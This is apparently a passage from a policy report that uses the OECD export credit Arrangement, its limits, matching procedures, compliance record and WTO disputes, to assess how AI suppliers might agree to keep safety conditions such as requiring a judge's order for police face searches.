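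Detection also costs money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI, and finds that they can sustain the pause only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either of them gains from cooperating. With the paper's illustrative numbers, cooperation is possible for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. In the two-supplier example, each supplier gains $100 a deal from joint restraint, so both would be better off without the agreement if audits and inspections cost each of them more than that.

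Suppliers can avoid much of this difficulty if they must notify each other of their terms before the sale. When A announces that it will drop the rule on face searches, B can match the offer while the buyer is still deciding. Both then have an even chance of winning again, and A expects to lose $600 instead of $500. A therefore gains nothing by cheating, even if it doesn't care about future deals. B's threat to match is believable because B would rather lose $600 by matching than $750 by keeping the rule. The Arrangement uses both notification and matching, and Hopewell (2019), in *Power Transitions and Global Trade Governance*, calls the threat of matching a powerful enforcement mechanism. The drawback for safety conditions is that if B does match A's looser terms, the buyer's citizens lose the safeguard whichever supplier wins, whereas a government that matches a cheap loan spends its own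 money.

The suppliers would still have to agree on which conditions to keep. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argued that expecting to deal with each other for a long time makes an agreement easier for states to enforce but can make it harder to reach. States that expect to live with the terms for decades have more reason to hold out for better ones. For example, the United States might insist on rules against diversion, while China holds out for rules that do not single out Chinese companies.

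### What an outsider changes

Suppose Supplier C, an outsider that never requires a judge's order, also bids. The odds with three bidders can be modeled as a lottery in which a supplier that keeps the condition holds one ticket and a supplier that bids without it holds three. With two suppliers, this matches Levit's odds, because a supplier that is alone in dropping the condition holds three of the four tickets.

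If A and B both keep the condition, C holds three of the five tickets, so A and B each have a 20 per cent chance of winning and expect to lose $800. If they both drop it, all three have an equal chance. A and B each expect to lose about $667 on the sale and $100 for the safeguard, or about $767 in total.

| What A and B do | Expected loss without C | Expected loss with C |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the condition | $500 each | $800 each |
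| Both drop it | $600 each | $767 each |
| Only A drops it | A $350, B $750 | A $671, B $857 |

With C in the market, A and B are about $33 worse off when they both keep the condition than when they both drop it. Better monitoring cannot help, because the agreement no longer benefits them even if both obey it. They would benefit from it again only if each valued the safeguard at more than about $133, which is what the rise in their chances from 20 to 33 per cent is worth when both drop the condition.

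Even then, the agreement is harder to sustain with C present. If A and B each value the safeguard at $150 and C is absent, they keep to the agreement when the weight they place on the next deal is at least 0.4. With C present, that weight must be at least 0.825.

The $133 may also be too low. That figure is right only if A and B care just about what they themselves sell, but they may care whether the buyer's police have to ask a judge, whoever supplies the software. Their restraint preserves that rule only when one of them wins, which happens in two deals out of five. In that case, each would have to value the safeguard at more than about $333.

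C benefits from the agreement while staying outside it. It wins 60 per cent of the time if A and B keep the rule, but only a third of the time if they cut or if it joins them. It therefore has a reason to join only if it values the rule itself and expects A and B to drop it otherwise. C may need to offer only slightly looser terms. *Cascading Noncompliance* (Bunte, Gertz and Zeitz, 2020) quotes a 1986 warning about export credit that the best strategy for nonmembers was to offer interest rates "just below the consensus rates".

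Bunte and colleagues show how one member that competes heavily with an outsider can stop obeying a club's rules and give other members a reason to stop too. In their invented example, Korea, Canada and France belong to the club and China does not. Each member gets a benefit of 1 from obeying the rules and bears a direct cost of 0.5, plus a cost equal to the share of its competition that comes from countries breaking the rules. At first, China accounts for 0.2 of each member's competition, so each has a net gain of 0.3. Then China's share of Korea's competition rises to 0.6. Korea now loses 0.1 by obeying, so it stops. China still accounts for only 0.2 of the competition Canada and France face, but Korea accounts for another 0.4. They too now lose 0.1 by obeying and have a reason to stop.

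An agreement on AI exports might last longer for some goods than for others, because few companies outside it can supply advanced chips in large quantities, but many can sell police software that searches camera footage. A single agreement covering both would be at risk if the members that mainly sell police software left first and the others then had to compete with them.

### When the example does not fit

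Some buyers will pay for safety conditions, although the example assumes that buyers dislike them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The businesses bear the cost of safety failures, so they are willing to pay the provider for extra safety training, even though the provider faces no liability. A finance ministry that wants to protect its tax records might likewise prefer the supplier with the stricter security terms, in which case dropping those terms would lower a supplier's chance of winning the deal. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls a situation like this Harmony, meaning that each side does what benefits both without an agreement. Harmony is much less likely for limits on surveillance.

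The opposite case is deadlock, in which at least one side prefers no restraint at all to restraint by everyone. Suppose B puts no value on the judge's order. It expects to lose $500 whether both suppliers keep the rule or both drop it, so it gains nothing from an agreement. If the rule also costs B money to administer, B does better when both drop it. Monitoring and patience cannot solve this, because there is no shared gain to protect. Oye advises anyone who observes conflict to "think Deadlock" before asking why states failed to achieve a common interest. Hopewell uses the same term for China's position on export credit, and argues that it reflects legitimate development aims rather than irresponsibility. A country trying to build an AI industry could similarly see safety conditions as rules that protect the companies already in the lead.

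To break a deadlock, the other suppliers have to change what the reluctant one stands to gain or lose. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which describes a "geopolitical safety prisoner's dilemma", proposes that democracies admit only AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. That could persuade a company that hopes to sell in Europe or the United States. It would have less effect on one that sells cameras mainly in Africa and Asia, unless the standards also covered what it sells there.

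The example also leaves out people outside the bargain. This matters less for export credit, because much of the cost falls on the exporting countries. Kohler, Salant and colleagues (1984), in *Economic Cost and Benefits of Subsidizing Western Credits to the East*, concluded that Western taxpayers and consumers lost more from subsidised loans than export industries gained, and that only the importing countries clearly benefited. Governments that agreed to limit the subsidies were therefore saving their own countries money.

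Suppliers may have less reason to protect limits on surveillance, because dropping them mainly harms the buyer's citizens. Suppose that dropping one does $400 of harm to those citizens, but the supplier minds only $20 of it. Without an outsider, an agreement would then save each supplier just $20 a deal, which might not cover the cost of the inspections. Restraint would hold only if each supplier's weight on the next deal were at least 0.92. On their own, suppliers would probably agree first on conditions against diversion and theft, which protect their own interests. They would have more reason to include the judge's order if voters, courts or campaigners at home penalized them more for dropping it.

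## How does the export credit agreement work?

The Arrangement limits how generous a government may be on each term of an export loan. It also gives the other participants time to match a looser offer before the buyer accepts it. The first version, in 1978, left several terms unrestricted. Governments could still compete on those terms, so the participants spent the next two decades adding limits.

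### From a subsidy war to a gentlemen's agreement

Before the 1970s, the United States offered long loans at close to market rates. European agencies could not easily raise money for such long periods, so they offered shorter loans at subsidised rates. Levit describes the result as a stalemate that kept exporting governments from cooperating.

Oil prices rose sharply in 1973 and left most industrial countries with trade deficits, which they hoped to shrink by exporting more. Interest rates rose too, so governments paid more to offer foreign buyers cheap loans. In the United States, long-term rates went from 6 per cent in 1973 to 14 per cent in 1980. Governments kept lending anyway, and between 1972 and 1982 export credit agencies' long-term loans, guarantees and insurance grew almost fivefold.

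Finance ministers first discussed a limit informally at a World Bank and International Monetary Fund meeting in 1973. In 1976 a few governments adopted the "Consensus", a set of parallel promises that each made on its own. A larger group agreed on the Arrangement in February 1978, and it took effect in April. OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) lists twelve original participants, counting the nine members of the European Economic Community as one. Some of these governments had already reached understandings on single products, including ships in 1969 and satellite ground stations in 1972.

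The United States had the most to gain from a limit on interest subsidies, because it subsidised least. In 1973 the British agency lent at about 8 percentage points below domestic interest rates, the French at 3 points and the American at half a point, according to figures that Levit reproduces. Andrew Moravcsik recounts in *Disciplining Trade Finance* (1989) that American pressure helped get reluctant governments, including those of France and Japan, to agree. France would have to give up part of its subsidy. Japan had low interest rates at home, so a common minimum could force it to charge foreign buyers more than its own market rate.

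### The limits on each term

A government can make a loan more attractive by changing any of its terms, so the Arrangement sets a limit for each. It covers official credits with repayment terms of at least two years. The table compares the main limits in the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) with those in force in 2003, as Levit described them. Aircraft, ships, nuclear power plants and climate projects have separate rules.

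| Term | Limit in January 2026 | Limit in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Down payment | Buyer pays at least 15% of the contract value | The same |
| Local costs (work and goods from the buyer's country) | Extra support of up to 50% of the contract value, or 40% in rich OECD countries | Up to 15% |
| Repayment period | 15 years at most, or 12 for ordinary power plants | 8.5 years for richer countries, 10 for others |
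| Fixed interest rate | At least the government bond yield plus 1 percentage point | The same for most currencies, with fewer bond maturities |
| Risk premium | Minimum based on the country, the borrower and the length of the loan | Minimum based mainly on the country and its government |
| Tied aid | Gift element of at least 35%, or 50% for the least developed countries | The same |

The longer repayment periods date from 2023, when the participants loosened several terms. Buyers must also repay in regular instalments. The first is normally due within a year of the start of the repayment period, because a lender could otherwise hide a subsidy in a long delay.

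The minimum interest rate, officially called the Commercial Interest Reference Rate, applies when a government lends at a fixed rate or helps a bank to do so. Each currency has its own rate, which is set every month at one percentage point above the yield on government bonds in that currency. Governments borrow at roughly that yield, so a loan at the minimum rate should contain no interest subsidy.

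The risk premium is a separate fee for the chance that the borrower will not repay. The participants place most countries in risk categories from 0 to 7. For a loan to a government in categories 1 to 7, with a standard insurance policy that covers 95 per cent of the loan, the basic formula is:

minimum premium (as a percentage of the loan) = a × H + b

H, the time at risk in years, is half the period over which the lender pays out the money plus the whole repayment period. The numbers a and b rise with the country's risk, from 0.09 and 0.35 in category 1 to 1.1 and 1.8 in category 7. Private borrowers usually pay more, and riskier borrowers get a discount on very long loans.

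Suppose that the government in the opening example wants to buy its national data centre from Supplier A for $100 million. Its country is in category 4, and its finance ministry will borrow the money. A commercial bank will pay out the loan over two years of construction, and the ministry will repay it in half-yearly instalments over the next twelve years. A's export credit agency insures 95 per cent of the loan and helps the bank to offer a fixed rate. The limits then work out as follows:

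- **Down payment:** the ministry pays at least $15 million itself, which leaves a loan of $85 million.
- **Interest:** the rules match the bond to the loan by adding the two years of construction, half the repayment period (six years) and half the gap between instalments (a quarter of a year). The total of 8.25 rounds to an eight-year bond. If that bond yields 4 per cent, the ministry must pay at least 5 per cent.
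- **Premium:** the time at risk is 1 + 12 = 13 years, and in category 4 the numbers are 0.55 and 0.35. The minimum premium is therefore 0.55 × 13 + 0.35 = 7.5 per cent of the loan, or about $6.4 million.

The repayment period may not exceed the useful life of the goods or, where appropriate, of the project. A twelve-year loan is therefore possible only if the data centre as a whole is expected to last that long. A buyer of chips alone would probably have to repay sooner.

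Tied aid is aid that the recipient has to spend on the donor's exports. Although the agreement is meant to limit subsidies, it sets a minimum for how generous tied aid must be, because mixing a small amount of aid into an ordinary loan is a cheap way to win a contract. A government that has to give away at least 35 per cent of the value will offer tied aid less often, and is more likely to have development in mind when it does. To measure the gift, participants compare the size of the loan with the present value of the repayments. At the discount rate of 5.9 per cent that Levit uses, an interest-free loan of $1 million, repaid in one sum after 20 years, is worth about $318,000 today, so about 68 per cent of it is a gift.

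Two further rules restrict tied aid. Participants may not normally offer it to countries above the World Bank's lower-middle-income group, or for projects that could pay for themselves on commercial terms. The second rule would probably exclude a data centre that rents out computing power, while one that only runs a free tax helpline might qualify. Neither rule applies to the least developed countries, or to most aid with a gift element of 80 per cent or more.

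### Closing one loophole after another

Buyers care about the total cost of a loan, so limiting one term achieves little if another is unrestricted. If A's government cut the interest rate on the data centre loan by one percentage point, the ministry would save about $5.3 million over the twelve years of repayment. If the rules forbade this but did not limit the premium, the government could save the ministry the same amount by cutting the premium from 7.5 to 1.25 per cent.

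The participants began by limiting interest rates. The 1978 minimum was between 7.5 and 8 per cent for every currency, so when market rates climbed well above 10 per cent, governments could obey it and still offer a large subsidy. In 1983 the participants raised the minimum to between 10 and 12 per cent and introduced separate, market-based minimums for currencies with low interest rates. Market-based minimums did not apply to loans to all countries until September 1995.

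Participants could use aid to get around the interest rate rules, and they limited this in stages. They raised the minimum gift element of tied aid from 20 to 25 per cent in 1985, and in 1987 they agreed to raise it to 35 per cent. In December 1991 they agreed on the restrictions on tied aid for richer countries and commercial projects, which they applied from February 1992.

The participants next turned to premiums. They put premiums on their list of future work in 1994, and in 1997 they agreed on minimums for the risk of lending to a country or its government. Export credit agencies had until April 1999 to change their internal rules and train their staff. Premiums for the separate risk of lending to a particular company had no specific limits until the participants agreed on a common method in 2010.

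The process was slow because the participants decide by consensus. Levit sees an advantage in the slow pace, because participants could test each limit before adding the next and nobody had to accept a complete system at the start. The drawback was that governments had years to use whatever the agreement did not yet limit.

The participants never closed every gap. When Levit wrote in 2004, American exporters were complaining about "market windows". These were lenders in Canada and Germany that had government backing, but those governments said the lenders gave no official support. The participants could not settle the argument because they had failed to agree on a definition of official support. Some governments also offered aid that was formally untied but came with an understanding about whose goods the recipient would buy. In 2002 the US Congress authorised EXIM, the American export credit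 agency, to go beyond the Arrangement's limits to match market windows, and told the Treasury to negotiate rules on untied aid. Under the current text, participants have to notify each other of much trade-related untied aid, but the limits on tied aid do not apply to it.

AI suppliers could shift from one condition to another in the same way, but the shift would be harder to measure. On the data centre loan, one point of interest is worth 6.25 points of premium. There is no such conversion rate between inspecting chips and requiring a judge's order for face searches. Participants could not calculate which of two bids was looser overall, so they would have to set a separate minimum for each condition they cared about.

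### One loan, from offer to matched offer

A's offer of a twelve-year loan is within the limits, but A's government still has to give notice of it. Participants must do this at least ten calendar days before they commit to a loan that runs for more than ten years and exceeds 10 million special drawing rights. (A special drawing right is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth somewhat more than a dollar.) The notice names the buyer, describes the project and lists the main terms of the loan. It goes to all the other participants and to the OECD secretariat. The participants exchange these messages in confidence, though they have also agreed to share information about notifications with outsiders.

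Suppose A's government gives notice on 1 March. B's government, also a participant, has received an application from its own exporter and asks about A's terms. A's government has seven calendar days to reply. From 11 March, A's government may commit to the loan, and B's government may offer identical terms, giving notice as early as it can. If it does, the ministry can get the same loan whichever supplier it chooses.

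Participants have more time to question some offers. For example, if A's government had calculated a lower premium by relying on a guarantor in a safer country, any other participant could ask for a discussion. A's government would then have to wait another ten days.

Nobody has gone beyond the limits yet. Now suppose that Supplier C, whose government is an outsider, offers the ministry eighteen years to repay. A's government may match this, even though participants may not normally exceed fifteen years for such a project. It has to follow these steps:

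1. **Check the offer.** A's government must make every reasonable effort to verify that C's government really supports the terms. The ministry has an obvious reason to exaggerate them. C's government may answer questions, but the Arrangement does not bind it to do so.
2. **Give notice.** A's government tells the other participants that it intends to match, using the procedure that would apply if a participant had made C's offer. For an eighteen-year loan this means another ten calendar days. If A gives notice on 15 March, it can commit itself on 25 March. If bids close before then, it must give notice as early as possible.
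3. **Let others match.** B's government sees the notice and may offer eighteen years as well. Matched terms count as complying with the Arrangement.

All three suppliers now offer eighteen years, so C has lost its advantage and the ministry has to choose on price and quality. The participants can still win the sale, but only because they adopted the outsider's terms.

They could instead agree on a common line, which sets the terms that all of them will apply to one deal or one type of case. It can be looser or stricter than the usual limits. B's government might propose on 15 March that nobody offer more than sixteen years for the data centre. The secretariat circulates the proposal without naming its author, although it may tell a participant that asks. The others have 20 calendar days to respond, and a single rejection blocks the proposal. If nobody has objected by then but some have not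 responded, those participants get eight more days, after which silence counts as acceptance. The common line takes effect three days after the secretariat announces it, which would be about 15 April.

The rule on silence prevents a participant with no interest in the deal from holding up the rest. But a month is a long time in a competitive tender, and a participant that expects to win with looser terms can refuse. Common lines are therefore most useful when the participants hear of a problem early and want roughly the same outcome.

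Under the text that Levit studied, a government could also exceed the limits on its own initiative if it gave at least ten days' notice, allowed time for discussion and accepted that others might match its terms. She knew of no other international agreement that handled exceptions this way. The current text has no such general permission for export credits, so a government that wants to exceed a limit normally has to match a rival's terms or win support for a common line.

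If A's government has reasonable grounds to suspect that B's government has secretly offered eighteen years before anyone else, it can report them to the secretariat, which passes the information on. B's government then has two working days to clarify its terms. After that, any participant can ask for a special meeting, which the secretariat must organise within five working days. B's terms may not take effect until the participants know the outcome. If somebody has found out about the offer, this delay gives the others a chance to respond before they lose the sale.

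Tied aid follows a slower procedure. For most larger offers, a government must give notice at least 30 working days before it commits itself or bidding closes, whichever comes first. Other participants can ask for a feasibility study and question whether the project needs aid. If the offer lacks substantial support among them, the government may still go ahead, but it must write to the OECD's Secretary-General to explain what overriding non-trade national interest requires the aid, then wait at least ten more working days. The other participants therefore cannot block the aid, but they learn the government's reasons before it proceeds.

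### The laws behind a non-binding text

The participants never ratified the Arrangement as a treaty. Any of them can leave by emailing the secretariat, and the withdrawal takes effect 180 days later. But two bodies of binding law give governments further reasons to stay within its limits.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures bans subsidies that depend on exports, and this ban can cover export credits. A government may not lend to foreign buyers at less than its own cost of borrowing, or charge premiums too low to cover its agency's long-term costs and losses. The WTO agreement makes an exception, known as a safe harbour, for export credits that follow the interest rate provisions of an "international undertaking" that at least twelve original WTO members had joined by 1 January 1979, or of a successor to it. The Arrangement fits this description,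 though the WTO agreement does not name it.

The exception gives governments a legal reason to follow the agreement's voluntary limits. A government that follows them has a defence if another WTO member complains about its loans. Otherwise, it may have to justify the loans under the ordinary ban. Governments outside the agreement can also use the exception if they apply the agreement's interest rate provisions in practice. Premiums have to meet the WTO's requirement on costs and losses, so the participants designed their minimum premiums with it in mind.

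Each new version of the Arrangement replaces the last and, according to the OECD, counts as a successor agreement under the exception. So when the participants revise their interest rate rules, they also change its terms for other WTO members that may rely on it. After WTO disputes between Brazil and Canada over aircraft, the participants rewrote the Arrangement in December 2003, partly to make it easier for outsiders to apply.

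The export credit agreement's safe harbour is valuable because WTO members have already accepted a ban on export subsidies. An AI supplier agreement would start without a similar exemption to offer governments that join, because no comparable worldwide ban exists on selling AI without safety conditions.

The Arrangement's other legal support is European law. In April 1978 the Council of the European Communities adopted a decision applying the Arrangement's rules to member states. The Council replaced that decision in December 2000, and an EU regulation has applied the rules since 2011. A French or German agency that exceeds the limits without following the procedures therefore breaks EU law as well as a gentlemen's agreement.

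## Was the export credit agreement obeyed, and what enforced it?

Governments appear to have kept to most of the limits on ordinary export loans. They evaded the agreement mainly by subsidising exports through channels the limits did not cover, such as aid. The agreement had no court and no penalties, so other pressures must have made them comply.

### Levit's compliance scores

Levit checked whether each participant's export credit agency followed seven rules, which she sorted into four groups: interest, repayment, the size of the loan and the premium. Each group counts for one point, so a country can score from 0 to 4. Agencies keep their customers' business confidential, so she could not examine individual loans. She relied on what agencies told exporters on their websites and in annual reports, and on an OECD handbook of national systems. She reasoned that an agency has little to gain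 from telling customers that it limits its generosity unless it really does. She and two research assistants rated every agency separately and then settled their differences.

Levit gave an agency 100 per cent for a rule if the agency explicitly claimed to follow it, and 75 per cent if compliance seemed likely, for example because the agency claimed to follow the Arrangement in general. She gave 25 per cent if she found no information, and zero if the agency appeared to break the rule.

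| Group | Rule | Points available | Levit's rating | Points given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Minimum interest rate | 1 | No information | 0.25 |
| Repayment | Start of the repayment period | 0.33 | No information | 0.08 |
| Repayment | Maximum repayment period | 0.33 | Complies | 0.33 |
| Repayment | Regular instalments | 0.33 | Complies | 0.33 |
| Size of loan | Down payment | 0.5 | No information | 0.13 |
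| Size of loan | Local costs | 0.5 | Complies | 0.5 |
| Premium | Minimum premium | 1 | Probably complies | 0.75 |
| **Total** | | **4** | | **2.4** |

Participants averaged 3.4 in 2003. Most scored 3.8 or more, and the United States scored 4. Greece, New Zealand and Spain lowered the average, mainly because they published too little for Levit to judge. She also scored the G7 countries, which provided more than 85 per cent of official export credit, at five points between 1982 and 2003. Their average stayed between 3.4 and 3.8. Individual countries' scores changed more. After 1994, Italy's rose from 3.3 to 3.8, while Canada's fell from 3.7 to 3.3.

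### What the scores leave out

The treatment of missing information makes some scores very uncertain. If New Zealand followed all three rules on which Levit found nothing, its score should be about 3.8, and if it broke all three, about 1.9. Levit chose 25 per cent because a silent agency might be hiding something but is still more likely to comply than one that openly says it doesn't. That is a reasonable guess, but it means an agency can score low because its website is poor.

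A high score may overstate compliance, because an agency can publish a rule and then waive it for an important customer. Levit's best evidence against this is her own experience as a lawyer at EXIM, the American agency, from 1998 to 2000. She attended hundreds of meetings of its credit committee and could not recall a standard loan that went beyond the limits. But that is one person's memory of the agency with the best score. A similar index for AI exports would be easy to build from suppliers' standard terms, but it would miss a supplier that published a rule on face searches and then dropped it in a confidential contract.

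The steady G7 average is also less impressive than it looks. Levit measured each year against the rules then in force, so a government could score well in 1982 while still subsidising interest rates heavily. Her only source for the earlier years was the OECD handbook, which the other participants also read. But the scores did not fall even though the rules became much stricter over these two decades.

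Another difficulty is that the agreement counted both notified exceptions and matched offers as compliance. Levit therefore concludes that it was "virtually impossible not to comply" as long as governments followed the procedure. A complete record of loans might contain few breaches even though some of the loans were more generous than the limits allowed.

Other research supports Levit's main finding. Hopewell, who interviewed more than 45 negotiators and senior officials between 2015 and 2018, concludes that the agreement came close to eliminating the subsidy in its participants' export credits. Participants still lend, and the agreement does not limit how much. EXIM's *2025 Competitiveness Report* (2026) puts the activity of export credit agencies worldwide at $197.2 billion, up $13 billion in a year.

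Levit left out tied aid, ships and aircraft, partly because comparable information was harder to find. Governments fought hardest over these three areas.

### Evasion through aid and "market windows"

Participants could see from the start that governments might use aid to get around the limits. According to a State Department memo on the 1978 agreement, the European Community refused to provide annual reports on mixed credits, which combine an export loan with substantial aid. France was the best-known user of these credits.

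The participants' main response was the 1992 ban on tied aid for projects that could pay for themselves, known as the Helsinki rules. Lammersen and Owen (2001), in *The Helsinki Arrangement*, describe it as an attempt to settle a long dispute among industrialised countries over how much tied aid loans distorted trade. Tied aid then fell from roughly $10 billion in 1991 to less than half that by the late 1990s. The rules probably caused much of the fall, although many rich countries were also cutting their aid budgets in these years.

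Some governments used the exceptions. The ban did not cover tied aid worth less than 2 million special drawing rights, or somewhat under $3 million in the early 2000s. Spain, Austria and Denmark were the main donors of these small packages, and some of the money went to power, industry and transport projects of the kind the ban was meant to exclude. Even a small sale can lead to later orders for parts and extensions.

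Untied aid was a larger gap in the rules. According to the OECD's *Aid and export credits*, the participants agreed on a transparency scheme in 2004, partly to stop donors from using untied loans to get around the rules on tied aid. Donors announce projects before bidding opens and later report which countries' firms won. If a donor's own companies win nearly every contract, the other participants can at least see it. The scheme was first adopted for two years and has been extended eight times.

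Canada and Germany could score well on compliance and still compete outside the agreement's limits through "market windows". Export Development Canada told customers that loans on the government's account followed the agreement, but it treated loans on its own corporate account as commercial business to which the agreement did not apply. It did not have to notify other governments of these corporate loans, so they could not tell how many were cheaper than the rules allowed, and no reliable total exists. In Germany, the state bank KfW moved its commercial export lending into a separate company, which has operated without a state guarantee since 2008. Pressure from European competition law did more to bring about this change than the export credit agreement did.

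### The American tied-aid fund

The United States backed its complaints with money. In September 1985 President Reagan asked Congress for $300 million to compete with foreign mixed credits, and Congress authorised the fund, nicknamed the War Chest, the following year. According to GAO (2002), the audit office of Congress, the fund was meant to support the negotiation and policing of the tied-aid rules, and to match foreign offers so that American exporters could compete. The fund may have helped to persuade reluctant donors to accept the higher minimum gift agreed in 1987, but budget pressure was also pushing them to accept it.

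EXIM, then known as Ex-Im Bank, said in its principles for the fund that it would not use the money for routine support of American exports and would not normally be the first to offer tied aid. But it would use the fund "aggressively" against governments that broke the rules. Its targets included untied aid that was tied in practice, failure to notify, exploitation of the exemption for small projects, and refusal to accept the outcome of consultations among the participants. The bank would also consider matching offers that broke only the spirit of the rules.

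This discretion mattered because the worst evasions were technically legal. It also created a temptation to spend the money too freely, since an exporter that loses a sale will usually say that the winner cheated. American officials disagreed about how freely to spend it. The Treasury, which wanted to reduce subsidies everywhere, could at first direct how the bank used the fund. Congress changed this in 2002 after a dispute over one transaction. According to GAO, the two agencies then had to write the principles together, and the bank would make the final decision in each case.

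The fund also depended on timely information. A 2006 amendment in the U.S. Code lets the bank act on credible evidence that a country has a history of such offers when the bank cannot get details of a specific offer in time. The bank can therefore retaliate against a secretive rival, but it risks subsidising a sale that nobody else was subsidising.

### What kept governments in line

Governments enforced the agreement directly mainly through advance notice and the threat of matching each other's terms. A government that cheated secretly also risked a complaint from an exporter that had lost the sale. These threats worked because the limits were precise enough for officials to check an interest rate against the published minimum in a few minutes. If the participants had promised only to charge "reasonable" rates, they would have argued about what was reasonable every time they suspected a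 breach.

The officials also knew one another well. When Levit wrote, the participants included 23 of the 49 countries with official export credit, and their representatives met repeatedly at the OECD and elsewhere. Some moved between national agencies, the chairmanship of the group and the OECD's own staff. Five people wrote the first draft of the 1992 tied-aid rules in one day in Helsinki, finishing early enough for a sauna and dinner. Officials who expected to deal with the same people for years had a personal reason not to be caught cheating.

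Most of these officials worked for the agencies that would have to apply the rules, so they knew what was practical. They also built the rules into daily routine. When the minimum premiums arrived in 1999, EXIM's staff resisted them at first, but management insisted and trained every employee in the new system. After that, an employee who wanted to undercut a rival would have had to depart from the bank's normal fee calculation.

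Finance ministries were the agreement's strongest domestic supporters, because their budgets paid for the subsidies, which Kohler and colleagues had judged in 1984 to be a probable net loss for the exporting country. *Honor Among Nations* (1986), a RAND study by Kohler and Peter Reuter, treats the agreement as a way to restrict those subsidies and suggests how to develop it further. A ministry that opposed a subsidy could cite the agreement and tell the exporter that it was not free to grant one. Limits on police surveillance lack this kind of support, because no powerful department saves money when a foreign police force has to ask a judge before running a facial recognition search.

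### Two disputes at the World Trade Organization

Governments did take legal action over aircraft and ships. In June 1996 Canada complained to the WTO that Brazil was paying part of the interest on loans to buyers of regional jets made by the Brazilian company Embraer. Brazil, which was outside the export credit agreement, complained in 1997 about Canadian support for Embraer's rival, Bombardier. In August 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld rulings against both countries, which then had 90 days to withdraw the illegal subsidies.

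Brazil kept paying on aircraft it had already promised to support, arguing that it could not break its contracts. In 2000 the WTO allowed Canada to retaliate with trade restrictions worth up to 344 million Canadian dollars a year, but Canada did not impose them. In January 2001 Canada offered the American airline Air Wisconsin a cheap loan to buy Bombardier jets, and said openly that it was matching Brazil's terms. Brazil complained again and won in January 2002. A year later WTO arbitrators set Brazil's limit for retaliation at about 248 million US dollars, but Brazil did not retaliate either.

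The threat of matching did most to enforce the gentlemen's agreement on export credit, but the Air Wisconsin ruling showed that matching was no defence under binding trade law. Canada argued that the agreement permitted matching, so its loan should come under the WTO's exception for loans that follow the agreement's interest rate provisions. The panel rejected this, holding that a loan below the minimum rate does not conform to those provisions just because it matches somebody else's.

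The litigation changed behaviour, though slowly. Brazil rewrote its programme, and in 2001 a panel accepted that the new version could operate legally, because it allowed Brazil to keep to the agreement's minimum interest rates. But the two countries ended the dispute by negotiating. In 2007, eleven years after the first complaint, Brazil joined the main exporting governments in a new understanding on aircraft loans.

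Both sides in the shipbuilding dispute were participants in the agreement. In October 2002 the European Communities complained that South Korea was supporting its shipyards with cheap loans, guarantees and debt relief. In March 2005 a panel ruled that some individual loans and guarantees from Korea's export-import bank were illegal export subsidies. It did not rule against the lending programmes themselves, and it rejected the complaint about the rescue of indebted shipyards.

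Without waiting for the ruling, the Europeans had from 2002 allowed subsidies of up to 6 per cent of the contract price for European yards competing with Korean ones. Korea challenged this scheme, and in April 2005 another panel ruled it unlawful because WTO members must settle such disputes through the organisation rather than retaliate on their own. The scheme had expired three weeks earlier. OECD talks on a wider agreement to limit shipbuilding subsidies stalled that year. In 2018 Japan brought a new complaint about Korean aid to shipyards.

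In both disputes, the sales were over long before the last ruling, and the winners kept their contracts. Such a delay would be a serious problem for AI exports. The shipbuilding case took about two and a half years, long enough for a buyer to install a data centre and for its chips to become outdated. The WTO's procedure has also weakened since then. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a losing government could block a ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case.

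### Did the rules matter, or did states do what suited them?

Sceptics of international law argue that states follow rules only when the rules require what they would have done anyway. The export credit agreement gives this view some support. The participants decide by consensus, so no government had to accept a limit it firmly opposed, and many wanted to save money. This makes their high compliance less surprising.

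Levit accepts that self-interest explains why governments began to cooperate, but says it does not explain why they continued once subsidies had become cheaper. She also tests whether binding law made the difference, in which case scores should have risen after the WTO subsidy agreement of 1994, and members of the European Union, where the rules are law, should have scored higher than other participants. The G7's scores barely changed, and EU participants averaged 3.3 against 3.6 for the rest. Levit concludes that the agreement's own design was decisive, above all its precise rules, its constant exchange of information and its allowance for notified exceptions.

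This test is weaker than it looks because scores already close to the maximum had little room to rise, and statements to customers might not reveal a change in how agencies handled difficult cases. Ruling out two explanations also does not prove a third. Levit shows that governments could comply without a treaty, but she cannot show how much of their restraint came from the procedures rather than from tight budgets.

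The evasions are a better test because they show how the same governments behaved with and without a rule. Canada and Germany had the same reasons to save money on official loans as on market window loans, but they accepted limits only on the official ones and resisted them on the rest. After 1992, donors cut tied aid for commercial projects but kept giving it in packages just small enough to escape the ban. If thrift alone had restrained them, they would have had little use for the loopholes. The rules therefore changed what governments offered. But each rule affected only the kind of support it named, and the participants could close a loophole only when the governments using it agreed.

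## How far did the export credit agreement reach countries outside it?

Several governments followed the Arrangement's rules without joining it, mostly because they wanted something from the participating governments. China wanted little from them, and by 2014 it was lending more than any participant.

### Outsiders that followed the rules

In 2003 Levit scored a group of non-participants with the method she had used for participants. The non-participants averaged 3.0 out of 4, and the participants averaged 3.4. Non-participants applying to join the European Union also averaged 3.4. Some agencies said openly that they followed the rules. Romania's, for example, said it always used the Arrangement as a benchmark.

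The average score of 3.0 overstates how well outsiders as a whole complied. Levit counted about 26 export credit agencies outside the agreement, but she scored only those from OECD members, EU applicants, Taiwan and Hong Kong. That left out many that plainly did not comply, especially in Latin America. If the agencies she scored made up half of the 26, and the other half had scored 1 each, the average would fall to 2.0. Her figures are good evidence that outsiders could comply, but not that most of them did.

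EU membership was probably the strongest incentive for countries outside the Arrangement to follow its rules. Applicants have to show that they can apply EU law, which includes those rules, so governments that wanted to join had to accept limits on their export loans. The prospect of joining may have changed behaviour more than membership itself, since the law made little difference to the scores of countries already in the Union.

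The WTO's safe harbour gave other exporters, such as Brazil, a reason to follow the interest rate rules, but it matters only to a government that expects another country to bring a complaint.

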